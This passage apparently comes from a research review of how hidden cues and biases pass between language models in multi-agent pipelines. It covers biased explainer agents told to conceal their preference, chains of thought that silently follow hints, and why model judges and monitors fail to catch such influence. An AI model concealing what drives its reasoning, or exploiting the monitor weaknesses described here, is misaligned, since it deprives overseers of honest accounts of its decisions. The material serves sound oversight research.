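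The table shows FBS for these explanation-only runs. The margins are standard deviations, which Wu and colleagues obtained by repeatedly resampling the test students.

| Model | Math, favouring women | Math, favouring men | Portuguese, favouring women | Portuguese, favouring men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 | +0.228 ± 0.039 | +0.069 ± 0.033 | +0.018 ± 0.026 | +0.103 ± 0.031 |
| Qwen3.6+ | +0.145 ± 0.067 | −0.034 ± 0.058 | −0.003 ± 0.042 | +0.086 ± 0.041 |
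| GPT-5.4 | +0.066 ± 0.047 | +0.008 ± 0.038 | −0.006 ± 0.029 | +0.001 ± 0.027 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.006 ± 0.073 | +0.050 ± 0.076 | −0.067 ± 0.042 | +0.031 ± 0.040 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.031 ± 0.049 | +0.040 ± 0.056 | +0.005 ± 0.031 | −0.028 ± 0.028 |

Gemini-3's first figure is almost six times its margin, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Five of the 20 figures are more than two standard deviations above zero, whereas chance alone would typically produce one or none. All five come from Gemini-3 and Qwen3.6+. The other three models show no clear effect on either dataset.

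The margins are probably too narrow, though. Wu and colleagues ran each condition three times, and the explanation agent seems to have written one account per run. If so, each figure rests on three accounts written with the instruction and three without. Resampling the students doesn't measure how much the result would change if the agent wrote different accounts.

Wu and colleagues also gave the instruction directly to the prediction agent, without changing the explanation agent. On the Math data, with women as the favoured group, FBS was 0.476 for Gemini-3 and 0.183 for Qwen3.6+. A biased explainer's written account therefore had about half the effect of a direct instruction in Gemini-3 and about four fifths in Qwen3.6+, though the margins make the Qwen3.6+ ratio very rough.

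It is less clear how much of this influence was hidden. Wu and colleagues told the explanation agent not to reveal its preference, but they don't report checking whether it followed this instruction. Its standard prompt already included a request to examine differences between the sexes, so a biased account could have openly recommended leniency towards women without mentioning that anyone had asked for it. The prediction agent also received each student's sex, which it would probably have needed to apply such a recommendation.

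As with the wrong arguments that models wrote on request, a secret instruction may also produce more persuasive text than a professor's remark would.

### Whether combined biases exceed their sum

Wu and colleagues conclude that the combined effect of biases in several agents can exceed the sum of their separate effects. Their evidence comes from a longer pipeline with a conventional statistical predictor (not a language model) and a third agent that acts as a judge. The system uses the statistical predictor's estimate for a student if the prediction agent agrees with it, and otherwise the judge decides.

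The next table compares the sum of the three separate effects with the effect of biasing all three agents at once, again on the Math data with women as the favoured group.

| Model | Sum of the three separate effects | All three agents biased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

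The claim holds for two of the five models, and only Gemini-3's result is convincing. GPT-5.4's combined effect exceeds the sum by 0.033, which is less than its margin of error (about 0.05 on a rough calculation). On the Portuguese data, Gemini-3's combined effect was 0.140 and the sum was 0.113, a difference that is also within the margin of error. In the shorter pipeline with two agents, Gemini-3's combined effect on the Math data (0.497) was well below the sum (0.704).

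The longer pipeline's design probably explains the Gemini-3 result. Wu and colleagues point out that biasing all the agents causes more disagreements with the statistical predictor, which sends more cases to a biased judge. These two effects multiply. In an invented example, the statistical predictor would fail 100 borderline women. An unbiased prediction agent disputes 10 of these predictions and a biased one disputes 30. An unbiased judge passes 20% of the disputed cases and a biased one passes 80%. As a result, 2 of the women pass when both the agent and the judge are unbiased, and 24 pass when both are biased.

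- With neither agent biased, 2 of the women pass.
- With only the prediction agent biased, 6 pass, an increase of 4.
- With only the judge biased, 8 pass, an increase of 6.
- With both biased, 24 pass, an increase of 22.

The joint increase is more than double the sum of the separate increases, although neither agent has persuaded the other. This happens because a rule lets the bias affect the result only if two agents err.

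### Why a chain usually weakens a cue's effect

Now suppose that each model passes its rationale to the next, and that only the first model saw the professor's remark. Each reader argues for B with probability *u* after a rationale for B, and with probability *v* after a rationale against it. Then:

next model's rate of B = *v* + (*u* − *v*) × current model's rate of B

If the remark shifts the current model's rate by some amount, it shifts the next model's rate by (*u* − *v*) times that amount. In the earlier one-step example, *u* was 90% and *v* was 5%, so each step passes on 85% of the shift. A shift of 15 points becomes 12.75 after one step, 10.8 after two, 9.2 after three and about 3 after ten.

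In this simple chain the shift can't grow, because the difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. But the share of models that answer B can still rise from step to step. The table compares the earlier readers with readers that lean towards B themselves. The second group chooses B 98% of the time after a rationale for it and 25% of the time after a rationale against it.

| Stage | Earlier readers: B without / with the remark | Effect of the remark | Readers leaning towards B: B without / with the remark | Effect of the remark |
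|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 20% / 35% | 15 points | 20% / 35% | 15 points |
| Reader 1 | 22% / 34.8% | 12.8 | 39.6% / 50.6% | 11.0 |
| Reader 2 | 23.7% / 34.5% | 10.8 | 53.9% / 61.9% | 8.0 |
| Reader 3 | 25.1% / 34.4% | 9.2 | 64.4% / 70.2% | 5.8 |

With the second kind of reader, the rate of B doubles from 35% to 70% along the cued chain. Most of this increase would have happened without the professor's remark, which matters less at every step, but the cued chain alone would make it seem that the bias had grown. An experiment that follows a bias along a chain therefore needs a second chain that starts without the cue.

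The formula assumes that a rationale is either for B or against it, but real rationales can also become more or less firmly worded. If each model restates the previous argument a little more firmly, *u* rises along the chain and the shift fades more slowly. The shift could even grow for a while if the first model argued tentatively for B and later models argued more firmly.

### Four copies of one model in a row

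In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) measured how preferences change along such a chain, but without a second chain for comparison. They connected four copies of a model and gave each copy the question, along with the reasoning of all the copies before it. The 70 scenarios covered decisions such as who should get a kidney transplant or a work visa. Each described three people of different ages, genders and races, and the model had to divide 100% among them according to who should have priority.

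Li and colleagues score each answer with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. In their worked examples with three options, it equals two thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities. A split of 60%, 20% and 20% scores 0.267, and one of 70%, 20% and 10% scores 0.4.

The average score rose between the first and fourth copies for seven of the eight models. For DeepSeek-V3 it rose from 0.133 to 0.186, meaning the gap between the most and least favoured person widened from 20 to 28 points. For DeepSeek-R1 the gap widened from 40 to 58 points. Gemini-1.5-pro was the exception, and its gap narrowed from 22 to 18 points. For both DeepSeek models, at least 65% of the increase had occurred by the second copy. The chain formula gives a similar pattern, since each step moves the rate a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the level where it settles.

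Assigning different roles didn't prevent the increase in bias. Li and colleagues tried chains of a doctor, an engineer, a lawyer and a merchant, and chains in which a "reflector" evaluated the earlier analyses. The reflector lowered DeepSeek-V3's score from 0.147 to 0.091, but the summarizer that followed raised it back to 0.148. Mixing DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini produced a score between the two models' separate results.

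The Gini coefficient measures how strongly a model favours one option over others, whatever its reasons, so it is a stretch to call all of these results bias. In one published example, Qwen-Max gives a 50-year-old priority for a kidney over patients aged 80 and 90 because he is likely to live longer with it, and the score rises when the next copy of the model agrees more firmly. In another, only one of three job candidates has launched a diversity programme, so a preference for that candidate may have nothing to do with age, race or gender. A third example concerns whose account a website should suspend, and it isn't clear whether "priority" helps or harms the person.

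Nothing was hidden either, since every copy was given the three profiles and prompted to consider age, race and gender, and the printed rationales discuss these openly. Later copies could have reached the same preference from the profiles alone, and the earlier reasoning may only have increased their confidence in it.

Li and colleagues also added a sentence to a visa scenario that credits young people with many innovations. A Gemini model gave the youngest applicant 40% and each of the others 30% without the sentence. When it was included, the first copy of the model gave him 60% and the three later copies gave him 70%. The rise fits their view that each copy reinforces the last, but the later copies also saw the sentence, and this is a single example.

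### Agreement that looks like independent evidence

A cue's effect can grow if a reader sees several rationales and treats their agreement as evidence. Suppose five source models answer independently and a reader adopts the majority answer. If the professor's remark raises each source's rate of B by 15 points, from 45% to 60%, the chance of a majority for B rises by almost 28 points, from 41% to 68%. Part of the models' agreement then comes from one remark that all of them saw and the reader didn't, so it is weaker evidence than agreement among five competent models would normally be.

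The effect on the majority depends on how often each source already chooses B. If the remark raises each source's rate from 5% to 20%, the chance of a majority for B rises by only about 6 points, because three or more of the five sources will rarely choose B in either case. The effect also depends on how many sources saw the remark. If only one did, it can change the outcome only when the other four split evenly. If the sources normally choose B 45% of the time, a 15-point shift in that one source changes the chance of a majority for B by 5.5 points. If they normally choose it 20% of the time, the same shift changes that chance by 2.3 points.

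A group therefore protects the reader from a cue that reached only one member, but exposes the reader if the cue reached every member. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o copies with the correct answer rarely abandoned it when three peers had given the same answer.

A chain of models can make a single source look like agreement between several. A third model that reads the rationales of the first two seems to have two supporting arguments, although the second may just restate the first. Li and colleagues found that scores rose more when each copy received the reasoning of all its predecessors than when it received only the last one's.

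Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses a model from physics to describe when a group tips over into agreement. Let *m* be the share of agents that choose one of two options minus the share that choose the other. In a large group whose members all see one another's choices, *m* changes from round to round according to:

next *m* = tanh[β(*Jm* + *h*)]

Here *J* is how strongly the agents are pulled towards the others' choices, *h* is the agents' own leaning, and β is high when their answers contain little randomness. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Above the threshold β*J* = 1, even a tiny leaning can grow into a near consensus.

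For example, if β*h* is 0.05, an agent without peers would choose the favoured option 52.5% of the time. A group of such agents settles at about 55% if β*J* is 0.5 and about 94% if β*J* is 1.5. In real debates, which usually involve three to ten agents, the threshold is less sharp. Mixing different kinds of agents blurs it further.

Okawa's experiments fit the general idea. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano chose stocks together, and groups of six identical agents judged answers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. At a low sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, the portfolios shifted towards US stocks and the judges towards answers from their own model within one or two rounds. Groups at higher temperatures were less prone to these shifts. But all the agents started with the same leaning, so these results show how a shared bias grows, not how a hidden cue passes from one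 model to another. The equation also treats messages as votes and leaves out the arguments that come with them.

### Agents that voice stereotypes openly

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, tracked stereotypes in conversations between four agents. The questions came from BBQ and two similar benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, in a format where the right answer is always that there isn't enough information. In some conditions each agent had to represent a social group, sometimes one of the two the question compared. The agents cooperated, debated or competed over several rounds. The study measured *robustness*, the share of conversations in which no agent ends with a stereotyped answer.

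| GPT-4.1-mini on BBQ | Agents represent the groups in the question | Agents represent no group |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 86.4% | 93.1% |
| Four agents, cooperating | 84.3% | 93.1% |
| Four agents, debating | 77.6% | 92.8% |
| Four agents, competing | 26.7% | 86.5% |

When agents had no group, ordinary cooperation and debate had almost no effect on GPT-4.1-mini. Weaker models did worse; for example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 66.0% to 59.6% with cooperation under the same conditions.

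Some of the declines may come from the measure, because a conversation with four agents has four chances to fail. If each agent had an independent 86.4% chance of avoiding the stereotype, all four would avoid it in only 56% of conversations, even if they never communicated. The debating groups did better than that, and only competition did worse. The agents share a model and a question, so their mistakes are surely not independent, but a fair comparison would still need four agents that don't communicate.

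In the most extreme results Nguyen and colleagues report, communication made new bias emerge in up to 70% of cases, spread bias to more than 80% of agents and amplified it more than threefold. Amplification is the number of biased agents in a later round divided by the number at the start, so a group that goes from one biased agent to three scores 3, while one that goes from three to four scores 1.33. This may be why competition produced the worst final results for the GPT model but little amplification.

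The transcripts support the idea that readers amplify a bias they share. Agents that held the same stereotype quickly agreed on it, and most of the spread happened in the first round. Groups with fewer connections between agents were more robust. With five agents, Llama-3.1-70B reached a robustness of 70.7% when all the agents could see one another and 83.9% when they formed a chain.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested something closer to a hidden cue by instructing randomly chosen agents to favour or disfavour a group, without giving the other agents that instruction. Groups of GPT-4o-mini agents stayed fairly stable, but groups of 16 Llama-3.1-8B agents became noticeably less robust with only two instructed agents. The robustness measure includes every agent, so those two can lower it just by keeping their own stereotyped answers. The result therefore doesn't show how many of the other 14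 they persuaded.

### Judges that debate and judges that read other judgments

Developers also use groups of models to judge which of two answers is better. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether using a group reduces four known biases. They swapped the order of the answers, made one answer longer, added a claim that most people preferred one of them, or told the judges to reason step by step first. They then measured how often the verdict stayed the same, which they call the *consistency rate*.

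In one arrangement, a judge gave a verdict, a critic responded and the judge could revise. Consistency fell by 6.6 to 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval) after the first exchange, then stayed about level. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself, its consistency on swapped answers from the MT-Bench benchmark fell from 82.1% to 71.5%. In the other arrangement, a *meta-judge* read several independent judgments and either picked one or wrote its own. The average loss was 1.4 points. With four judgments to read, a GPT-4o-mini meta-judge that wrote its own verdict was more consistent on swapped answers than GPT-4o-mini alone, at 85.4% against 79.3% on the second benchmark.

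Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias and that meta-judges resist it. They may be right, but consistency would also fall if debate made the verdicts more erratic. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree, which could easily have that effect. Rerunning each debate with an unchanged prompt would show how often the verdict changes by chance. Consistency also fell on all four tests. It fell most for step-by-step reasoning, by about 11 points, and least, by about 4, for the claim about what most people prefer, which is the cue most like the professor's remark.

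There is some evidence that the critic's own bias matters. Ma and colleagues used a critic that they had modified to ignore the order of the answers. After one exchange with it, GPT-4o-mini's consistency on MT-Bench was 81.7%, compared with 66.7% after an exchange with its own copy and 79.3% with no critic. A critic that responds the same way to both orders can't pass on a preference for the first answer, but it also gives steadier feedback, so this comparison can't fully separate bias from instability either.

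Every judge and critic received the altered prompt, so when a judge changed its verdict after reading the critic's argument, the cause may have been the argument, the alteration or both.

### Simulated medical consultations

The potential harm is clearest in medicine. *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses* (Hassan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulated about 1,700 conversations between patients and physicians, based on MedQA exam questions and cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Implicit biases, which are unspoken attitudes towards groups of people, lowered diagnostic accuracy by up to 24%. Cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of reasoning, lowered it by up to 32%. The biases also affected which tests the system ordered and which diagnoses it considered, though not in a consistent direction. These percentages are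 the largest drops in the whole system's accuracy, and they don't measure how much bias passed from one model to another.

### How close each design comes to hidden transfer

The four studies in the table differ in how fully they separate the effect of the text from the effects of the cue itself and the reader's own biases.

| Study | Was the cue hidden from the reader? | Did the rationale omit it? | Does the design rule out the reader's own bias? |
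|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, only the explainer biased | Yes, although the reader saw each student's sex | The prompt demanded it, but no check reported | Largely, by comparison with an uncued explanation |
| Li and colleagues | No | No, the printed rationales discuss age and race | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues, ordinary conversations | No | No, agents voiced stereotypes openly | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues, one agent secretly instructed | Yes | Not reported | Partly, because the agents represented no group |
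| Ma and colleagues | No | Not consistently, as one printed judgment mentions the majority's view | No |

Wu and colleagues could fill the gap in their row without a new experiment if they kept the explanations. They would need to check whether the explanations that influenced Gemini-3 openly recommended leniency towards women, or only described the data in a way that made women seem less likely to fail. A human reviewer could catch the first kind by reading it, but might well approve the second.

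## Why reviewers of the text miss the bias

Suppose the second model only has to check the paragraph about the spoons, and it approves the text. This could happen for at least four reasons. A biased text may contain no false sentences. If nothing indicates that there was a cue, the reviewer can't rerun the source without it. The reviewer may also share the source's weaknesses and accept the same mistakes. And once one reviewer has approved the text, its agreement with the source looks like independent confirmation to the next reviewer.

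### No false sentence to find

The spoon paragraph is a fairly easy case, because it contains a false claim about specific heat. An argument for a wrong answer to a factual question usually has a flaw, even if it is only an omitted fact. An argument for a biased decision about a job or a loan need not have one. "He may be too senior for a mid-level role" can be a fair comment on a résumé. The bias is that the model makes the comment more often for some names than for others.

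Even a reviewer who knew exactly how a cue shifts the text would learn little from one chain of thought. In an invented example, a chain has 20 sentences. Each sentence favours the cued answer with a probability of 5% without the cue and 10% with it, independently of the others. A chain with exactly two such sentences is then only about 1.5 times as likely with the cue as without it:

(0.10² × 0.90¹⁸) / (0.05² × 0.95¹⁸) ≈ 1.5

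If the reviewer initially thought there was a 10% chance of a cue (odds of 1 to 9), reading the chain would raise that to about 14% (odds of about 1.5 to 9). The table shows the other possibilities.

| Sentences favouring the cued answer | Chains without the cue | Chains with the cue | Suspicion after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 12.2% | 4% |
| 1 | 37.7% | 27.0% | 7% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 28.5% | 14% |
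| 3 | 6.0% | 19.0% | 26% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 9.0% | 43% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 4.3% | about 65% |

The reviewer has to read at least five such sentences before it considers a cue more likely than not, and only about 4% of cued chains have that many. Reading the text makes the reviewer less suspicious in nearly 40% of cued chains.

A hundred chains would contain about 100 favourable sentences without the cue and about 200 with it, a gap far too large to be chance. But the reviewer usually has only one chain, and it can't compare that chain with the 5% and 10% rates unless someone has already measured them by running the source with and without the cue.

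### Asking other models to find the flaw

In 2025, Bogdan and other members of the group behind the original transplants informally asked other models to find the flaw in the logic of cued chains from DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B. They had hoped that a less capable model, such as the 1.5B sibling, could do it, but the smaller models consistently found no problem. Frontier models of the time often accepted the flawed reasoning too, although they could easily answer the same questions on their own.

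The group published no counts, so "often" could mean a third of the chains or most of them. The frontier models' failures are more interesting because a 1.5B model may lack the knowledge to spot a problem.

They also trained a classifier to tell cued chains from uncued ones by word frequency. It was right 65–75% of the time, depending on the set-up. Like "wait", words such as "maybe" and "alternatively" were rarer in the cued chains. So the text carries a weak trace of the cue. Suppose the classifier is right about 70% of the time on both kinds of chain, and 10 chains in every 100 are cued. It then flags 7 cued chains and 27 uncued ones, so only about one flag in five is correct. The classifier also learned from labelled examples, which a reviewer in a pipeline doesn't have.

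Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, ran a larger and stricter test on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. When a model got a mathematics problem wrong, they asked it again with a hint towards the *correct* answer, and kept the chains of thought that switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. A reviewer who checked every line of one of these chains would find a correct derivation of the right option, even though the model had chosen a different option without the hint.

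The researchers then measured how well various methods separated these chains from ones written without a hint. Their score, AUROC, is the chance that a method ranks a random hinted chain as more suspicious than a random unhinted one, so guessing scores 0.5. A classifier trained on the text scored 0.61 for Llama and 0.75 for Qwen. These scores may overstate how well the text reveals a hint, because all the hinted chains came from problems the model had failed and all the others from problems it had solved. A probe of the model's internal activations that used only the question scored 0.65 for Llama and 0.66 for Qwen, so for Llama the text classifier did no better than a method that never used the chain.

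They also asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 1,303 chains that human annotators had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. It scored 0.830 on chains with correct answers but only 0.679 on chains with wrong ones, which included 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful. Several automatic measures, such as deleting steps to see whether the answer changes, did not do detectably better than chance on the chains with wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a newer judge might do better. But the annotators had probably missed some unfaithful chains that looked sound, which would make the task seem easier than it is.

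### Explanations that lower the bar

None of those tests measured how often a capable model accepts a bad argument about a question it can answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They showed 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The models judged each answer with and without an explanation, both written by GPT-5.4 mini. The study used no hidden cue, so it is evidence only about reviewers.

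On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 28.6% when they saw a chain of thought, and 29.7% when they saw a plain justification. Arguments written with deliberate persuasion techniques worked no better than the plain ones. After reading a plausible explanation, judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect". Empty text in the form of an explanation reversed only 10% of those verdicts, so the judges were mostly responding to the content.

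With a chain of thought, the judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 11.7% instead of 23.3%. Cai and colleagues therefore separate a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from its willingness to accept answers. Twelve of the 14 judges became more willing to accept, while their ability showed no clear change on average. Rejecting fewer correct answers partly offset accepting more wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Someone who monitored only accuracy would hardly notice that the judges were accepting more wrong answers.

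On a separate set of 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly when asked directly. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers to these questions when they saw no explanation and 77% when they saw a persuasive one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, yet its rejection rate for wrong answers still fell by 6 points when it saw a persuasive explanation. The informal finding that models accept arguments against answers they know therefore holds up, but on easy questions the explanations changed only a small share of the verdicts.

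The effect also varies between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more wrong answers on the main set when they had an explanation, although Luna showed the usual effect on another dataset.

### Mistakes that reviewers read past

A biased rationale usually has no internal contradiction for a reviewer to find, because its steps support its conclusion. Some other flawed chains of thought are easier to catch. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later uses 13, the correct value, without mentioning the change. Anyone can find that error by comparing two lines.

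Reviewers also miss mistakes that are visible in the text. In a formal logic example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model had to show that something was "controlled" from the facts that it was operational and a dispenser. The model left out the rule needed to link these facts to the conclusion. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges marked it as valid, perhaps because they filled in the missing rule themselves. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested whether judges notice an altered step. One judge, o4-mini, tended to approve the bad steps with phrases such as "directly follows". The bad steps it accepted contained more procedural words, such as "let" and "substitute", and less concrete mathematics than the ones it caught.

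A nudged argument about the spoons is mostly ordinary prose, so it contains few of the concrete expressions that helped o4-mini. A reviewer may also fill in a missing premise from its own knowledge and then credit the source with correct reasoning.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations become easier to check as models improve. They used seven models and five benchmarks in mathematics and factual knowledge. Three other models judged whether each answer was correct, once from the answer alone and once with its justification.

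The study sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater had judged it correctly before seeing the justification. *Balanced verifiability* is the average, over the four groups, of how often the rater judges correctly with the justification:

v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Equal weights matter because, without them, a rater who approves everything would score well on a model that is usually right. With equal weights, such a rater gets 1 in the two groups of right answers and 0 in the two groups of wrong ones, which averages to 0.5.

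The most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest verifiability scores. Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models through their training. For one, Tulu3.1-8B, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose by up to 56 points, while verifiability barely changed. A training stage that used comparisons between better and worse responses made its wrong answers harder to catch. When raters had first accepted a wrong answer, the justification led them to reject it 72% of the time before this stage and 60% afterwards.

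Part of this may again be selection after the fact. A better model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining wrong answers are probably subtler, regardless of how it justifies them. Grouping by the rater's first verdict corrects for this only roughly. Still, the result shows that reviewers can't count on a better model's mistakes being easier to spot.

The justifications didn't help people either. In a small study, 19 students judged mathematics answers correctly 83.6% of the time from the answer alone and 80.9% of the time with a justification. Rewriting the justifications more clearly had mixed effects on the model raters. Adding facts that another model had checked consistently helped on the factual questions, which suggests that missing information was a bigger problem than wording in the original text.

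### A cause the reader doesn't know about

A researcher who planted the professor's remark knows about it, and can remove it and ask the source again. Judges in faithfulness studies also know something about the hint. Young told the panel of judges the type of hint, the answer it suggested and that the model had switched to that answer, so they only had to decide whether the chain disclosed the influence. A reviewer in a pipeline must first suspect that there was an influence.

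This obstacle is smaller for the spoon question than for a job application. The reader's copy of the question doesn't contain the professor's remark, so sending that copy to the source would repeat the run without the cue, even if the reader didn't know about the remark. If the source now answered C, the reader would know that something was odd. With an application, the cue is part of the material the source had to judge, so the reader would have to guess whether to change the name, the address or a line about speaking Spanish.

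A single rerun can also mislead. When Angdembay and colleagues asked the two models again without the hint, the models solved 59% of the problems they had failed the first time. A reviewer who reran one of these problems would usually get the same answer with and without the hint, and so would see no reason to investigate.

Reviewers may not notice from the text alone that something is missing. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with chains of thought about moral judgments, such as whether the behaviour in a picture is acceptable. They introduced one of three errors into sound chains. They deleted a sentence that the conclusion depended on and smoothed over the gap, made one sentence contradict the rest, or added a detail that wasn't in the picture or the description. Each of 800 people then read one chain and said whether it contained an error. Readers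 reported an error in 39% of the chains with an omission, 69% of those with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, and 15.5% of the sound chains.

Omissions were the hardest error for models to detect as well, but here the prompt made an enormous difference:

| Instruction to the model judge | False alarms on sound chains | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Invented details found |
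|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is a factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| The three error types, with definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| The same, plus a request to look for missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

With the generic prompt, the judge flagged 31% of the chains with an omission and 20% of the sound ones, so a flag was weak evidence of an omission. When the prompt listed the error types, the judge found more than twice as many omissions without raising more false alarms. When the prompt asked specifically for missing premises, the judge found a few more but also flagged half of the sound chains. Park and colleagues point out that this is circular, because a verifier's success depends partly on whether its operator already suspects the kind of error it should look for.

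This result is only suggestive, because these omissions differ from a missing cue. Park and colleagues deleted a step that the argument needed, so a careful reader could notice the gap. The argument from specific heat has no such gap, because the professor influenced the conclusion but was never a premise. His absence would therefore probably be harder to notice than a deleted step. A prompt that asked about outside influences might make a judge more suspicious, but the judge would still find no evidence of the professor's influence in the text.

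Wording also affects whether people report errors in a chain. They did so in 50.4% of the chains that Park and colleagues had worded cautiously and in 40.5% of those worded confidently. If a hint makes the source write "maybe" and "wait" less often, its reasoning may sound more certain and people may scrutinize it less. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

### Weaknesses that reader and source share

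A reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the source. The replication with smaller models suggested that related models follow the same arguments more readily, but unrelated models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after correcting for the agreement that higher accuracy alone produces.

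*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also made correlated errors with decision models, a separate kind of automated judge, when both scored work against a rubric. The study couldn't separate the possible causes, such as shared training data or a common tendency to read instructions too literally.

Cai and colleagues' results suggest that a shared weakness may matter most before the judge reads any explanation. GPT-5.4 mini, one of the 14 judges, sometimes judged its own wrong answers. Without an explanation, it rejected only 17.7% of them, the lowest rate of all the judges. Its own explanations lowered this to 13.5%, a relative drop of about a quarter, compared with about 30% for the average judge given a plain justification. GPT-5.4 mini already found its own wrong answers plausible and was not unusually susceptible to its own arguments for them.

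A reader can therefore miss the effect of a hidden cue if reader and source treat some of the same wrong answers as plausible, even if they react differently to professors. If the cue can push the source towards B because the source is uncertain about specific heat, a reader with the same uncertainty is poorly equipped to spot the error.

Choosing a reviewer that reliably agrees with the source wouldn't help. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce outputs to a specification and then judge whether the outputs met it. In a clinical setting, the models that agreed with themselves more often were also more likely to repeat mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This is a correlation across only ten models, but it is a good reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as a sign that the work is sound.

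### Agreement that isn't independent

When several reviewers approve a rationale, their approval is worth less than it seems if they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for a set of ten language-model judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, which sounds low. But the ten judges together provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for *n* equally correlated judges gives the same figure:

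effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping. As *n* grows, the effective number of judges approaches 1/0.21, or about 4.8, so even a thousand such judges would provide less information than five independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one system seemed significantly better only if they ignored the shared errors.

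Reviewers who all read the same biased paragraph should make correlated judgments, because the paragraph pushes them all in the same direction. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of rationales for right answers and 23% of rationales for wrong ones. One approval then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.90/0.23, or about 3.9, so someone who started at even odds would now be about 80% sure. Three independent approvals would multiply the odds by about 60 and make that person 98% sure. But if the second and third reviewers merely repeat the first one's reaction to the text, that person should still be only about 80% sure.

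The final reader can't easily tell these two situations apart, because it sees three approvals either way.

### Readers who know the answer and cues that need working out

A reader can reject B without finding the professor. If it has learned that metal has a lower specific heat than wood, it can reject B on the false claim alone. On Cai and colleagues' easy questions, the judges still rejected 77% of the wrong answers despite persuasive arguments. This agrees with the earlier finding that readers rarely accept an argument for an answer they would hardly ever give themselves. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) also found that strong judges use reasoning more selectively than weak ones, although well-written wrong chains still misled the strong judges.

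Knowing the answer gives reviewers only crude protection, though. When Park and colleagues' participants read a sound chain of reasoning, 27% reported an error in it if its verdict contradicted the benchmark's label, compared with 4% if the verdict matched. They seem to have judged the reasoning partly by its conclusion, which helps when the reader's own view is right. Judging this way doesn't help with a hiring decision, where there is often no right answer to know and a reader who shares the bias will agree with the conclusion.

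Some cues are also hard for the source to leave out of its text. Dhoot repeated an experiment that Emmons and colleagues had run only on Gemini models. The experiment included both the simple hints described earlier and complex hints that the model had to work out. One complex hint gave the correct letter as (X + D) mod 4, where X = 23, D = 3, and the letters are numbered from A = 0. The sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hinted answer is C.

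With the complex hints, the rate at which models silently followed the hint fell almost to the rate at which they chose the same answers with no hint. Even the worst model, Qwen3-32B, was only 5 percentage points above its no-hint rate. Models that did use a complex hint usually wrote out the calculation, so any reviewer of the raw chain of thought could see it.

It isn't clear why silent following fell. The models may have been unable to decode the hint without writing, or they may have been less inclined to follow an odd instruction. Dhoot checked the first possibility by forcing models to decode such hints immediately. Some models could, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which could multiply numbers of several digits without a chain of thought. Yet the rate of concealment didn't exceed 30% for any combination of model and task, even where the model had no need to write anything down.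 Dhoot warns that this openness is a habit, so it might disappear if developers trained models against a monitor that reads their reasoning.

A professor's opinion already contains the answer, and an applicant's name can shift a decision without any calculation, so either can influence a model without the model mentioning it.

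## Ways to detect or block the transfer

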